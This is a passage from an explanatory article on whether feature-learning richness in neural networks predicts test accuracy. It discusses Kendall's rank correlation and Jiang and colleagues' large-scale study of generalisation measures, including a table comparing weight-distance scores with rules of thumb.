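Changing only the architecture gives less extreme results, but the richer network can still be less accurate. A ResNet-18 was both richer and more accurate than a VGG-16 on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the VGG-16 was richer (D_LR of 0.0011 compared with 0.0031) but less accurate (93.3% compared with 94.8%).

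Feature learning and test accuracy seem much more closely linked when only a training setting changes. The richer network was always more accurate in the sweeps over learning rate and weight decay, and in the comparison with and without batch normalisation. The same was true of the networks trained on MNIST with rescaled targets, whose test accuracies were 92.7%, 92.4% and 88.3% from richest to laziest. But the link can fail even within a sweep, as Yeom and colleagues found when too large a γ lowered accuracy.

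### Ranking networks one setting at a time

These sweeps contain only two or three networks each. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested predictors much more rigorously in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, covering every combination of three choices for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, because differences in loss could otherwise have predicted test performance. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks in total.

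They scored more than 40 measures by how well each ranked the networks by generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. The basic score is Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs ranked correctly − pairs ranked wrongly) / all pairs

τ is 1 for a perfect ranking, −1 for a reversed one, and about 0 for an uninformative one. In the label-shuffling runs above, D_LR and accuracy order two of the three pairs the same way, so τ is 1/3, even though D_LR failed to detect the shuffling. *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning via Metric Learning* (2020), an entry to a competition that used this score, warns that results from few models can mislead.

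Even when tested on many networks, a measure can score above chance by detecting a single setting. On the networks of Jiang and colleagues, a measure that detects only depth and otherwise gives random values would achieve a τ of 0.362, because depth has a large effect on generalisation. They therefore also calculate τ among networks that differ in just one setting, average it over all combinations of the other settings, and then average over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this stricter test. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes the stricter score as only a partial fix, and Jiang and colleagues call it a small step towards identifying causes.

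In all four comparisons by Nam and colleagues (learning rate, weight decay, batch normalisation and target scale), the ranking by feature learning matches the ranking by test accuracy exactly (τ = 1). If the rankings were unrelated, this would happen by chance about once in 432 times. This is encouraging, but each comparison used only one combination of the other settings, so it is unknown whether the link would hold at a different batch size or width.

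Even a perfect score would not show that richness affects accuracy, since each setting could affect accuracy in some other way. Jiang and colleagues therefore also test how much information a measure adds about which of two networks generalises better when up to two of their settings are already known. They score each measure from 0 to 1, using its lowest value over all choices of known settings. Most measures score close to 0, and even the true generalisation gap scores only 0.05 with moderate noise added.

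The closest measure to richness in their study is the distance of the weights from their initial values. The table shows its τ for each setting, with the sign reversed so that positive numbers mean networks further from their initial weights generalise better. The last column shows the τ from ranking networks by the setting alone, using a rule of thumb such as "a larger learning rate is better".

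| Setting varied | Distance from the start | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Dropout | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Batch size | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Optimiser | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Width | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Depth | −0.53 | 0.91 |

Within a sweep over learning rate or weight decay, networks whose weights moved further during training usually generalised better, but the learning rate alone could have ranked them just as well. When depth varied, the relation reversed, so distance can't be used to compare architectures. A measure based on sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights, did better than distance. It scored 0.054 on the test with known settings, compared with 0.013 for distance, and its average τ was 0.52, compared with 0.34.

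Distance is only a rough substitute for richness, and D_LR or the change in the tangent kernel might work better. No published study seems to have tested either in this way. D_LR, at least, takes little enough compute to measure on thousands of networks. The networks from Zhao and colleagues' study of neural collapse would be a good place to start, because the study varies several training settings on fixed datasets.
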